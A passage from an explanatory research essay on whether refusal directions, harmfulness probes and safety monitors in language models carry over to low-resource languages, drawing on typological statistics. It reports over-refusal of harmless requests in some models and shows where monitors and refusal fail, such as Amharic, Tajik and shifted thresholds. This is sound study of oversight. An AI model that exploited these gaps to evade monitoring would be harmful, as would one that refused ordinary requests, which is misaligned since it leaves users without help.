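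A large negative $\beta_1$ would mean that the feature works less well in other scripts, even after allowing for tokens and training data. The random effects indicate how far the result might extend to new languages. Suppose the model predicts a success rate of 88 per cent (2 on the equation's scale) for a typical language that resembles Yoruba in script, tokens and amount of training data. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 1 between families and 0.5 between languages within a family, and that geography has no effect. For a language in an untested family, the 95 per cent range would be about 45 to 99 per cent. Although the average is high, it would be unwise to rely on the feature in that language without testing it.

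The regression also replaces the assumed correlation in the earlier calculation with an estimate. If we ignore geography and write $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_l^2$ for the variances of $f_j$ and $l_j$, then on the scale of the equation

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_l^2}$$

Brinkmann and colleagues' 23 languages would be a poor basis for estimating the effect of language family. Six of the families have only one language each, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the family from the effect of the language. The estimate would therefore depend almost entirely on Indo-European.

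It is also hard to separate the effects of script, tokens and data with so few languages, because languages that differ from English in one of these respects often differ in the others. Boguraev and colleagues found more transfer between languages with similar grammar, but those languages also tended to have similar tokens and more related words, and the researchers had too little data to tell which of these mattered. They found more transfer than in their controls even between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens can't be the whole explanation.

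Interpretability researchers can run experiments, whereas typologists can't rerun the history of Turkish with a different alphabet. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) describes models trained from the start on romanised or phonetic text instead of the usual scripts. Researchers can also change how much of each language is in the training data, as Harrasse and colleagues did. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends an easier check, which is to compare scripts as Karne did with Serbian.

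The comparison with typology also has limits. Different communities learned Turkish and Spanish, so the two languages are at least partly separate outcomes. Inside a multilingual model they share parameters, so one accident of training can affect every language. Testing more languages in the same model does not average out such accidents, so researchers have to test several models. Even these may not be independent if their developers trained them on much of the same web text.

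Related languages resemble each other because their speakers learned from earlier speakers, but a model has no access to this history. Language family and geography can affect a model only through the similarities in grammar, words and spelling that remain in its training text. Once a regression includes good measures of those similarities, family and geography may explain little more.

Typologists control for shared descent and contact between languages because either can make a pattern look universal when it isn't. Why the probe works in Yoruba matters to the company when users write differently from the test examples. For instance, a probe that relies on English loanwords may miss a request phrased entirely in Yoruba.

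It also matters when the company wants to predict how the probe will do in a language it hasn't tested. Researchers can check such predictions by fitting the regression without one language family and then predicting that family's results. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) uses this method to predict how much training in one language helps a model in another. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.73 when whole families were left out and 0.78 when whole scripts were left out, compared with 0.14 for a model that used only the languages' scripts. Grammatical information therefore helped to predict results in families that weren't used to fit the regression. That study predicted performance, so researchers would have to run the same test on individual features before relying on the method for a probe.

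## How many languages a universal claim needs

Suppose a feature behaves as its label predicts in all 23 languages that researchers test. It may still fail in others, and the sample can only limit how common such exceptions are. Let $p$ be the share of exceptions among all the languages the claim is about. If the researchers pick $n$ of these languages at random, and each is an independent case, the chance that they meet no exception is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the share of exceptions:

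$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If exceptions were more common than this, more than 95 per cent of such samples would contain at least one. The approximation comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and it works best for large samples.

| Independent cases, all conforming | Upper limit on the share of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
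| 14 | 19% |
| 23 | 12% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Twelve per cent of the world's languages is about 850. The 12 per cent limit is too low for the 23 languages that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, because they come from only eight families. If related languages always gave the same result, the limit would be 31 per cent.

Some claims rest on fewer languages. Zhou and colleagues extended their comparison of separately trained models to Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic, and all four fitted the pattern. A pattern that failed in half of all languages would pass four such tests one time in 16. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests whether models encode grammaticality in a "language general" way in German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. If all five fitted, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of languages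 that don't fit would be 45 per cent.

Researchers also have to define what counts as an exception before they look for exceptions. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests methods for steering a model to write in each of 32 languages, and the best method scored 84.5 per cent on average. A similar average could come from roughly equal scores in all 32 languages, or from perfect scores in 27 and complete failure in the other five.

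### Claims that something is impossible

In 2014 Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson estimated how many languages linguists need to examine before they can call a type of language impossible. They took 138 features from the *World Atlas of Language Structures* and treated the distribution of types among the recorded languages as the true one. They then drew random samples from this distribution and counted how often a sample contained no example of a type that does exist. A linguist with only that sample might wrongly conclude that the type was impossible.

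Bickel's slides *Beyond universals* reproduce Piantadosi and Gibson's main result. Piantadosi and Gibson needed between about 250 and nearly 1,500 languages to bring the error rate down to 5 per cent, depending on how they allowed for related languages. In the most favourable version, the rate fell below 1 per cent only after 500 languages, and in some versions 2,000 were not enough. They suggested 500 independent languages as a rule of thumb, but the atlas has only 212 language families, and even those aren't fully independent. A separate Bayesian analysis also led them to conclude that samples can very rarely justify an absolute universal.

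The numbers are so high because many real types are rare. In *Why Statistical Universals are Better than Absolute Universals*, Dryer (1998) counts 202 genera with subject-first languages, 48 with verb-first languages and four with object-first languages. At that rate, a random sample of 30 genera would miss object-first languages 62 per cent of the time, and a sample would need about 190 genera to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. In 1977 Geoffrey Pullum argued that there was no evidence for such languages and offered an explanation for their absence. Shortly afterwards Desmond Derbyshire described Hixkaryana, a language of Brazil in which "the jaguar grabbed the man" has the order "man grabbed jaguar".

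The rule of thumb may be too low. Piantadosi and Gibson could only measure how often samples miss types recorded in the atlas, which may not include the rarest ones. By the formula above, even if 500 languages conformed, there could still be about 40 exceptions among the 7,000 alive today.

In *On Edge*, a post to a mailing list for typologists, Bickel (2014) accepted that samples can't establish absolute universals. He added that nobody knows which kinds of language disappeared when human populations shrank tens of thousands of years ago, so today's languages may not be a fair sample of what is possible. Verkerk and colleagues took up another of Piantadosi and Gibson's proposals, that anyone who claims a universal should report how strong the evidence is. They reported this for if-then tendencies, which doesn't settle whether any kind of language is impossible.

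A theory can sometimes rule out a pattern in every language, which a sample can't do. The four words in "these five young lads" can be arranged in 24 orders. *A formal universal of natural language grammar* (Steedman, 2020) starts from a theory in which grammar can only join neighbouring pieces, and shows that it rules out two of these orders, "five lads these young" and "young these lads five". Linguists have reported 21 of the 24 orders in at least one language, and the three unreported orders include both of the forbidden ones. If the three were random, this would happen one time in 92.

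However, seven of the 21 orders come only from Shupamem, whose speakers can choose among many orders. Guglielmo Cinque, who made the main survey, argues that such alternatives shouldn't count. Without them, ten orders are missing, and the coincidence would happen about one time in six. Culbertson, Schouwstra and Kirby (2020) also note that careful analyses of these phrases exist for only about 700 languages, so any one order could be absent by chance. Still, Steedman's theory lets us predict which orders nobody will find, while the argument that models share concepts to save space doesn't allow predictions that specific.

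### What an exception does to a claim

Greenberg's sample contained only six languages with verb-subject-object order. All six had prepositions, as his universal 3 requires, but a sample that small can't rule out an exception rate of up to 39 per cent. In Dryer's much larger database, 20 genera have languages that fit the rule and five have languages that break it. A single exception is enough to refute the universal as Greenberg worded it, but the tendency remains.

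A single exception weakens a statistical claim much less. If one of 23 independent languages is an exception, the upper limit on the share of exceptions rises from 12 to about 19 per cent. Refuting a statistical claim takes a better sample, like the one Dryer used against the common belief that languages with the object before the verb also tend to put adjectives before nouns. Among such languages, he found adjectives before nouns in 62 genera and after nouns in 96, and the second order was more common in five of his six areas.

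Only languages that meet the condition of an if-then claim can be exceptions to it. Japanese can't be an exception to universal 3 because its verbs come last. The condition therefore makes the claim harder to refute, but it also reduces the number of languages that count as evidence for it.

Researchers may be tempted to rescue a failed claim by adding a condition that excludes the exceptions. Languages with the verb before the object nearly always put relative clauses after the noun, as in "farmers who grow fruit". The only exceptions in Dryer's data were Chinese languages, where the order is roughly "grow fruit farmers". Chinese languages use tone to distinguish words, so limiting the rule to languages without tone would remove every exception. Dryer gave this example as a warning, since tone has no obvious connection with relative clauses.

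John Hawkins narrowed a proposed universal to exclude its known exceptions. Languages that begin sentences with the verb tend to put possessors after the noun, and Hawkins knew of two exceptions. Both put adjectives before the noun, so he limited the rule to verb-initial languages that put adjectives after it. Dryer later counted seven exceptions to the rule without this limit. Three put adjectives before the noun and four put them after, so the adjective order shared by Hawkins's two exceptions was a coincidence.

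The same thing could easily happen with language models. Rahbar's agreement probes, for instance, failed in four of 17 languages: Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic. Suppose somebody wants a condition that excludes these four languages, and has 20 yes-or-no properties to choose from, none of which has anything to do with the failures. If each language has each property on the toss of a coin, all four will agree on any given property one time in eight. The chance that they agree on at least one of the 20 is

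$$1-\left(\tfrac78\right)^{20}\approx0.93$$

so a condition that rescues the claim will almost always be available.

A condition is legitimate only if other researchers can check whether a language meets it before they see the result. Haspelmath discusses consonants like "f" and "v", which speakers make with the lower lip and upper teeth. Languages are more likely to develop and keep these sounds if most of their speakers have upper teeth that overlap the lower ones. Researchers can check this condition by examining speakers' teeth, without hearing the language.

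Rahbar's probes did worse in languages whose grammar differed more from that of the others (correlation −0.74). The claim that the probe works in languages with similar grammar can be tested, because an existing database measures grammatical distance independently of the probe's results. The test would need new languages, since the original 17 suggested the claim. The claim that the probe works in languages the model represents well would be circular if the only evidence of good representation were the probe's success. The phrase "safety-aligned languages", used in research on refusal, needs the same scrutiny.

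Defenders of a universal can also loosen the definition of one of its terms. Vietnamese speakers can split *cà phê* ("coffee") to make *cà với phê* ("coffee and the like"), which counts against the claim that every language has words that can't be interrupted. A defender can reply that Vietnamese words are interruptible in special circumstances. Bickel prefers to record how languages differ and try to explain why. Interpretability researchers can similarly report a feature's success rate in each language.

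### Testing every language on a list

Dryer calls a claim testable if some conceivable evidence would show that it is true and other evidence would show that it is false. An absolute claim about all possible human languages isn't testable in this sense, because no amount of data can show that it is true. A claim about a finite set of languages is testable, because somebody could examine every one. A company that supports a fixed list of languages can do this for its list, but typologists can't do it for all the languages people have actually spoken, since most died out unrecorded.

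*DEPART* (2026) compares models in 54 languages. Imagine that a company supports these 54 and tests a probe in 40 of them, chosen at random. If $K$ languages on the list are exceptions, the chance that all of them are among the 14 untested languages is

$$\binom{14}{K}\Big/\binom{54}{K}$$

The chance of missing every exception is 6.4 per cent if there are two and 1.5 per cent if there are three. If the probe works in all 40 languages, the company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the list has no more than two exceptions. If the probe also works in the other 14, the list has no exceptions. Whether the languages are related then no longer matters, because the company has tested each one directly and doesn't need to infer, say, the Italian result from the French one.

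Brinkmann and colleagues tested all 23 languages that Aya-23-8B supports. If a feature worked in all of them, that would justify a claim about those 23 languages, but it would not rule out the feature failing in 12 per cent of human languages, or possibly more.

Testing the whole list removes the uncertainty about which languages to choose, but each language still needs enough sentences. The formula for languages also applies to sentences. If a probe makes no mistakes on 299 randomly chosen sentences in Yoruba, its error rate on sentences of that kind is probably below 1 per cent. Across 54 languages, at least one of these limits is likely to be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that all of them hold, the company can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/54, which raises the requirement to about 695 sentences per language.

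Suitable text exists for testing some concepts. *DEPART* uses FLORES-200, a collection of professional translations into 200 languages, including all 54 on the paper's list. The collection's encyclopedic and news text would be adequate for testing a plural feature, but it contains little that resembles a harmful request. The company would have to collect such requests itself, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model or added a language.

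### What the list leaves out

A single name on a list of languages, such as "Arabic", can cover very different kinds of text. "I want" is *urīdu* in Standard Arabic, *ʿāyiz* in Egyptian Arabic and *bghīt* in Moroccan Arabic. A test set in Standard Arabic would contain only *urīdu*, which people seldom use in casual messages.

People also mix languages. A user in Delhi might type "mujhe ek recipe chahiye" ("I need a recipe"), which is Hindi with an English noun, in Latin letters. Fifty-four languages make 1,431 pairs, and speakers can mix each pair in any proportion, so nobody can test every combination.

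Spelling also matters. Careful writers of Yoruba mark tone with accents and put dots under some vowels, which distinguishes *ọkọ* ("husband"), *ọkọ́* ("hoe") and *ọkọ̀* ("vehicle"). In a hurried message all three may become "oko", which is also the word for "farm". An Egyptian who types in Latin letters may write *ʿāyiz* as "3ayez", using the numeral for a consonant that English lacks. Romanisation can greatly affect a model, as it did for Urdu in the experiments by Verma and colleagues.

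The company can add the most common of these forms to its list and test each one separately. For the rest, it has to go back to sampling, using the messages its users send. Suppose it collects 299 harmful requests at random from its Yoruba-speaking users, each from a different person, and the probe catches every one. It can then be 95 per cent confident that the probe misses fewer than 1 per cent of such requests, in whatever mixture of dialects, languages and spellings those users write. It can't find these requests by searching for messages that the probe flagged, because that would leave out the ones the probe missed.

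## Harmfulness and refusal as a test case

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports the first evidence, from English, that chat models' refusals of harmful requests depend on one direction, $r$. Researchers find $r$ in much the same way as the negation direction described earlier, by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Adding $r$ to the activations made models refuse harmless requests as well. Several groups of researchers have since tested the claim in other languages, adding ones that models know less and less well.

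### Fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to put such prompts into 13 more languages, including Arabic, Thai, Korean and Yoruba. They computed a direction for each language from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and the directions were close to parallel. Intervening with a direction from one language also changed how often models refused in the others.

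Without the interventions, the parallel directions would be weak evidence, because $r$ contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from AdvBench and other collections made for safety testing. Balani and Panda found that, given one prompt from AdvBench and one from Alpaca, length alone identifies which is which 69 per cent of the time. Differences in length and phrasing partly survive translation, so they could make the directions more alike even if a model had no common concept of harm.

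Wang and colleagues also measured how distinct the harmful and harmless prompts are within each language. For each activation, let $a$ be its average distance from the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance from those in the other group. The separation score is the average of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is near 1 for two tight groups that are far apart, and near 0 for groups that overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.50 for English but only 0.22 to 0.24 for German, Chinese and Thai. The line from the harmless group to the harmful one points the same way in each language, but the groups overlap more outside English. Wang and colleagues think this overlap explains why models refuse less reliably in other languages.

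Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation. Llama complied with 83 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 per cent in German, yet the separation score was higher for Yoruba (0.32). The score compares the two groups only with each other, so in Yoruba they could be well separated and still both lie on the side where the model doesn't refuse, just as a constant shift can push probe scores below an English threshold.

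### "Safety-aligned" as a condition

Wang and colleagues limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests. The claim is therefore an implicational universal: if a model refuses reliably in several languages, its refusal directions for those languages are interchangeable. Directions computed from Yoruba transferred poorly, but this isn't a counterexample because Yoruba doesn't meet the condition.

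Researchers can measure refusal rates before they compute any directions, so the condition isn't circular, but its boundary is vague. Wang and colleagues highlight compliance rates above 10 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B exceeded this in ten of the 14 languages, including German, Chinese and Thai, which they treat as safety-aligned. In practice, they exclude only Yoruba.

Their method also favours languages that meet the condition. Before computing a direction, they dropped harmful prompts that the model seemed unlikely to refuse. In a language where it rarely refuses, few examples remain, so the estimate of the direction is probably poor, whether or not the model has a shared one.

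Whether a language is safety-aligned also depends on the model, so a list of such languages needs to name the model. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four models on the same 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B refused all of them in English, but in Somali Llama refused 7 per cent and Gemma 60 per cent.

The 13 languages left after excluding Yoruba come from six families, and eight of them are Indo-European. If results within a family had a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier calculation, the 13 languages would provide about as much evidence as four independent ones. Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

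### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three such languages, Belarusian (a close relative of Russian), Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (an Iranian language of Central Asia). The table gives her results, with Yoruba for comparison. The resource class runs from 0 (least data and tools) to 5.

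| Language | Resource class | Harmful requests not refused | Separation score | Not refused after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 | |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 | |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |

Ivanova concludes that universality is "graded rather than binary". Adding the English direction almost eliminated harmful compliance in Belarusian, but more than 40% of the harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik were still not refused. She takes this to suggest that the English direction has a limited effect in languages that the model represents differently.

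These numbers can also be read more favourably. The English direction reduced compliance with harmful requests by 47 percentage points in Bashkir and 49 in Tajik, the two weakest languages, compared with about 24 in Belarusian, where the model complied much less to begin with. The direction clearly has an effect in Bashkir and Tajik, though not enough to make the model safe.

The results were less favourable for directions computed from languages other than English. A direction computed from Belarusian affected refusal in most of the other languages about as well as the English one. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. Either the model has no usable refusal direction in these languages, or the prompts give too poor an estimate of it.

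The choice of layer matters too. At layer 30, which Ivanova used for the main comparison, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one (cosine −0.01). The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. A study of only one layer could therefore miss a language's signal that is present elsewhere in the model.

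Five languages in one model are not enough to establish what the gradient follows. Belarusian is the only language in the middle of the gradient, and it may benefit from its similarity to Russian, which the model handles far better. The order of the bottom two is also uncertain, because the 95 per cent intervals for Tajik (0.061 to 0.082) and Bashkir (0.045 to 0.061) meet at 0.061.

Tajik is the most informative of the three because it belongs to the same family as English and is largely mutually intelligible with Persian. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that three models refused between 67 and 92 per cent of harmful requests in Persian, whereas Ivanova's model refused 8 per cent in Tajik. The two studies used different models and different software to judge the answers, but these differences are unlikely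 to explain such a large gap. Language family alone therefore doesn't predict where refusal fails. Aziz and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 82 per cent of harmful requests in Thai but only 41 per cent in Sinhala, although Sinhala, unlike Thai, is in the same family as English.

Script could be part of the reason. Tajik speakers write in Cyrillic and Persian speakers in Arabic script, so the same word for "book" is spelled *китоб* in Tajik and *کتاب* in Persian, with no characters in common. Researchers could write the Tajik prompts in Persian script and check whether the separation score rises. If it did, the model would have the relevant knowledge but not connect it to Tajik's Cyrillic spelling.

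The "not refused" figures also need care because they count any reply that isn't a refusal, including a confused one. Ivanova's prompts were machine translations that she checked using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and she is least confident about Bashkir. If a prompt is garbled or the model can't read it, a failure to refuse is weak evidence about safety.

### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* that models do understand such prompts but fail to connect them to refusal. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using a literal and a localized version of each harmful prompt. Native speakers corrected a literal translation, then rewrote it to sound more natural in their community. For "Can you help me open a fake bank account?", the literal Swahili version uses *bandia* for "fake" and the localized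 one uses *feki*.

For each language $\ell$, they subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on harmful ones to get $r_\ell$. They then calculated how much of the English direction it retains:

$$\frac{r_{en}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{en}\cdot r_{en}}\times100$$

The retained component is the cosine between the two vectors multiplied by the length of $r_\ell$ relative to $r_{en}$, as a percentage. It can be low because $r_\ell$ points in a different direction from $r_{en}$ or because $r_\ell$ is short. For Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was 0.46 and $r_\ell$ was 59 per cent as long as the English vector, so the retained component was 27 per cent. For the other 11 combinations of language and model, the retained component was between −7 and 9 per cent with literal prompts, and six of those values were negative. Localizing the prompts changed the results little.

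The vectors for literal and localized prompts were very similar, with cosines from 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues infer that the models encode the harmful concepts in these languages without routing them to the safety mechanism.

This doesn't follow, because two prompts can produce similar activations without the model understanding either. The Swahili prompts about the bank account differ in only one word. The calculation adds to the similarity, since the researchers subtracted the same average for safe prompts from both. Write the two vectors as $g+a$ and $g+b$, where $g$ is whatever separates both kinds of harmful prompt from the safe ones. If $a$ and $b$ are equally long and at right angles to $g$ and to each other, the cosine is

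$$\frac{|g|^2}{|g|^2+|a|^2}$$

If $g$ is five times as long as $a$, this is $25/26$, or 0.96, although $a$ and $b$ have nothing in common. $g$ may also be unrelated to harm. The safe prompts came from different datasets in different languages, including a collection of English–Twi parallel text for Twi, so part of $g$ may be the difference between a question and an ordinary sentence.

The mismatched datasets also weaken the finding that so little of the English direction survives. Even a model that handled Twi perfectly could produce a low figure if the safe Twi prompts were a different kind of text from the safe English ones. Translating the same safe prompts into every language, as Wang and colleagues did, would remove this problem.

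Native speakers' assessments of the models' answers suggest that comprehension was often poor. They rated Mistral weak in all four languages. The main text cites one of Mistral's Swahili answers as a case where the model "clearly understands" a harmful request and complies, but according to the note printed with that example, the model failed to understand the literal prompt and had only a limited understanding of the localized one. According to the note for Llama in Swahili, the model understood the prompts and showed concern about safety. Llama in Swahili is also the combination that retained 27 per cent.

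The clearest sign of understanding and the strongest refusal signal occur together. In the other cases, the models may lack a link from harm to refusal, or they may not have understood the request. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. The comprehension check described earlier would help separate the two explanations.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Recognising a request as harmful and declining to answer it are separate steps in a model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a direction for each. Moving activations along the harmfulness direction made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Moving them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of the request. Wang and colleagues computed their direction by contrasting harmful prompts likely to be refused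 with harmless ones, so it may mix the two concepts.

Refusal isn't a single thing in English either. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that the usual direction accounts for refusals of harmful requests but not for mistaken refusals of harmless ones. The activations for wrongly refused prompts lie among those for prompts the model answered.

Aziz and colleagues tested whether models still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in languages where they refuse less often. They extended Wang and colleagues' prompts to 23 languages and grouped the languages by their share of web text. On average, three models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in the best-resourced languages and 43.9 per cent in the six least-resourced (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They then scored every prompt along one direction computed from ten well-resourced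 languages. For most languages, the AUC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) was above 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The direction therefore still distinguished the two kinds of prompt in languages where the models often failed to refuse. But harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages, and the researchers had to add more of the direction there to get the most refusals. This may explain some of Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik, where adding more of the English direction might have worked better.

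A low score explains only part of the failure to refuse. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier with a few examples from each low-resource language and used it to decide when to strengthen the signal for harm. In Amharic, it correctly flagged 84 per cent of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B. For 52 per cent of all the harmful requests, the classifier flagged the request and the researchers strengthened the signal, but the model still didn't refuse. A classifier can evidently detect information about harm that doesn't lead the model to refuse.

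Refusal rates can also overstate safety. Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba, but it also refused 39.8 per cent of harmless ones. A model shouldn't count as safety-aligned in a language unless it answers ordinary requests in that language.

The high AUCs depend on how easy the harmless prompts are to recognise. Balani and Panda also tested their English-trained probe with harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. Such a prompt might be "How do I kill a frozen computer program?"

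| Language | AUC with ordinary harmless prompts | AUC with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

These figures are for Qwen2.5-7B, and those for Aya-Expanse-8B are similar. In Amharic, the probe did little better than guessing once it could no longer rely on obvious differences in topic and wording. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself is weaker in low-resource languages.

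Poor translation is an alternative explanation, since "kill" may be translated as a word that applies only to living things. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about the same on this comparison, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. This makes poor translation less likely to be the main cause. However, the comparison measures character overlap across the whole set of prompts, so it could easily miss the loss of the one word that makes a request harmless.

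Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, controlled for wording differently, by replacing the harmful phrase in each prompt with a harmless one of similar length. They trained a separate probe in each of 18 languages. The probes worked well (AUCs of at least 0.85) in all but the least-resourced languages, and those for Yoruba and Zulu did little better than chance in the late layers. The probes' directions in the least-resourced languages were nearly perpendicular to the English ones. Even the successful probes may simply have memorised the words that the researchers replaced.

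Together, these studies support the claim that harmfulness, like refusal, is universal across languages only to a degree. A direction found using English data can usually separate flagrantly harmful requests from ordinary ones, even in a language with little data. It is much less reliable when the difference is subtle, and in Amharic it may be useless then.

### Larger and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models often refuse more consistently. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested Llama in six less-resourced European languages, including Latvian and Slovenian. The 8-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 18.5 per cent of harmful requests on average, and the 70-billion-parameter version to 4.4 per cent.

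Training in English alone was not sufficient even for a large model. Krasnodębska and colleagues took a 70-billion-parameter model with its refusals disabled and taught it to refuse again. After training on only English examples, it gave harmful answers to 9.1 per cent of requests in the six languages, compared with 0.8 per cent after training on examples in all 12 languages they studied. The English training set was also much smaller, so the amount of training may account for some of the difference.

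Some newer models resist harmful prompts well in languages where older ones did not. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that harmful prompts succeeded 0 per cent of the time in both Amharic and Belarusian with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, they succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time in Amharic but 26.8 per cent in Belarusian, even though Amharic is the lower-resource language. The low rates for OpenAI's gpt-oss are less impressive, because it also refused many harmless requests in every language.

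These tests measured only behaviour, so they can't show whether the newer models use the same direction in every language. But they make it possible to test Wang and colleagues' claim. If the Qwen model now reliably refuses harmful requests in Amharic and still answers harmless ones, Amharic meets the condition, and if the claim is right, its refusal direction should be interchangeable with the English one. Finding that it is would be better evidence than the same result in another European language, while finding that it isn't would be a counterexample.

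In most languages in the original sample, plentiful data, good comprehension and reliable refusal occurred together, so it was hard to tell which of them a shared direction depends on. Bashkir and Tajik don't help to distinguish them, because they probably lack all three. Korean is more useful because it has far more training data than Bashkir, yet Aziz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused only about half of harmful requests in it. Wang and colleagues found that directions computed from Korean still worked in other languages, so patchy refusal may matter less than poor comprehension. A universal claim based on well-resourced languages has an unstated condition, which researchers can identify only by testing languages that have some of these advantages but not others.

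## What a monitor needs in order to work in every language

If a model seldom refuses harmful requests in Amharic or Tajik, its developer may rely on a monitor to catch them. But users choose which language to write in, so a monitor protects only as well as it works in its weakest language. An overall catch rate can hide this weakness. For example, if 95 per cent of harmful requests are in languages where the monitor catches 75 per cent of them, and the rest are in a language where it catches 20 per cent, the overall rate is still 72 per cent.

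Users who mean no harm also lose protection. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Yue Deng and others, which found that a model was about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to provoke it.

Accuracy can hide a monitor's failure within a single language. Suppose a monitor sees 1,000 requests in Yoruba, 100 of them harmful, and flags 20 of the harmful ones and nothing else. It classifies 92 per cent of the requests correctly and never raises a false alarm, but it misses four out of five harmful requests. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several published monitors flagged too little outside English, so they missed much of the harmful content despite good accuracy.

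### What each kind of monitor assumes about language

A probe works in a language only if the monitored model represents harm in that language in a form the probe can detect. The great advantage of a probe is speed. In one timing from *Latent Safety Probes*, running the model over a prompt took about 1.2 per cent of the time needed to generate an answer and have a second model judge it.

More elaborate probes depend on further assumptions. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary linear probe and, only when the probe is unsure, add more complex terms that multiply activations together. If "unsure" means a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the monitor stops early whenever the score, before conversion to a probability, is below −2.2 or above 2.2. They trained and tested the monitor on WildGuardMix, an English dataset. For a harmful English prompt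 that scores −1, the monitor would add the complex terms. If scores in another language were 2 points lower, the same prompt would score −3, and the monitor would pass it as clearly harmless without using those terms.

Another kind of monitor, often called a guard, is a separate language model that reads the text of a request or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. A guard doesn't depend on how the monitored model represents harm, but it has to understand the language the text is written in.

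A third kind of monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The agents that Mukherjee and colleagues tested wrote their reasoning almost entirely in English whatever the language of the task, so this kind of monitor might need only English. However, if the model misreads a Yoruba request, the monitor will read the same mistake in the model's English reasoning. The monitor would also need new tests if developers trained their models to reason in the user's language. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes a test on written reasoning, but as part of its English benchmarks.

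### A shared direction with the wrong threshold

An English threshold can fail in another language even when the two share a direction for harm, as in the earlier example of a constant shift. To see how much this matters, suppose that the scores of harmless English requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful ones a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same spread. The company accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless requests, which puts the threshold at 2.33. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probe catches

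$$1-\Phi(2.33-3)\approx 0.75$$

of the harmful requests. In a second language, every score is 1 point lower. The mean for harmful requests is now 2, and the probe catches only

$$1-\Phi(2.33-2)\approx 0.37$$

The AUROC (also called the AUC) depends only on the gap between the two means. It is $\Phi(3/\sqrt2)\approx0.98$ in both languages, so a study that reported only the AUROC would not reveal a problem.

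The table adds a third language, where the harmless requests score as they do in English but the harmful ones score 1 point lower.

| | Mean scores, harmless and harmful | AUROC | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Caught after resetting the threshold to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 and 3 | 0.98 | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| Second language | −1 and 2 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% | 75% |
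| Third language | 0 and 2 | 0.92 | 1% | 37% | 37% |

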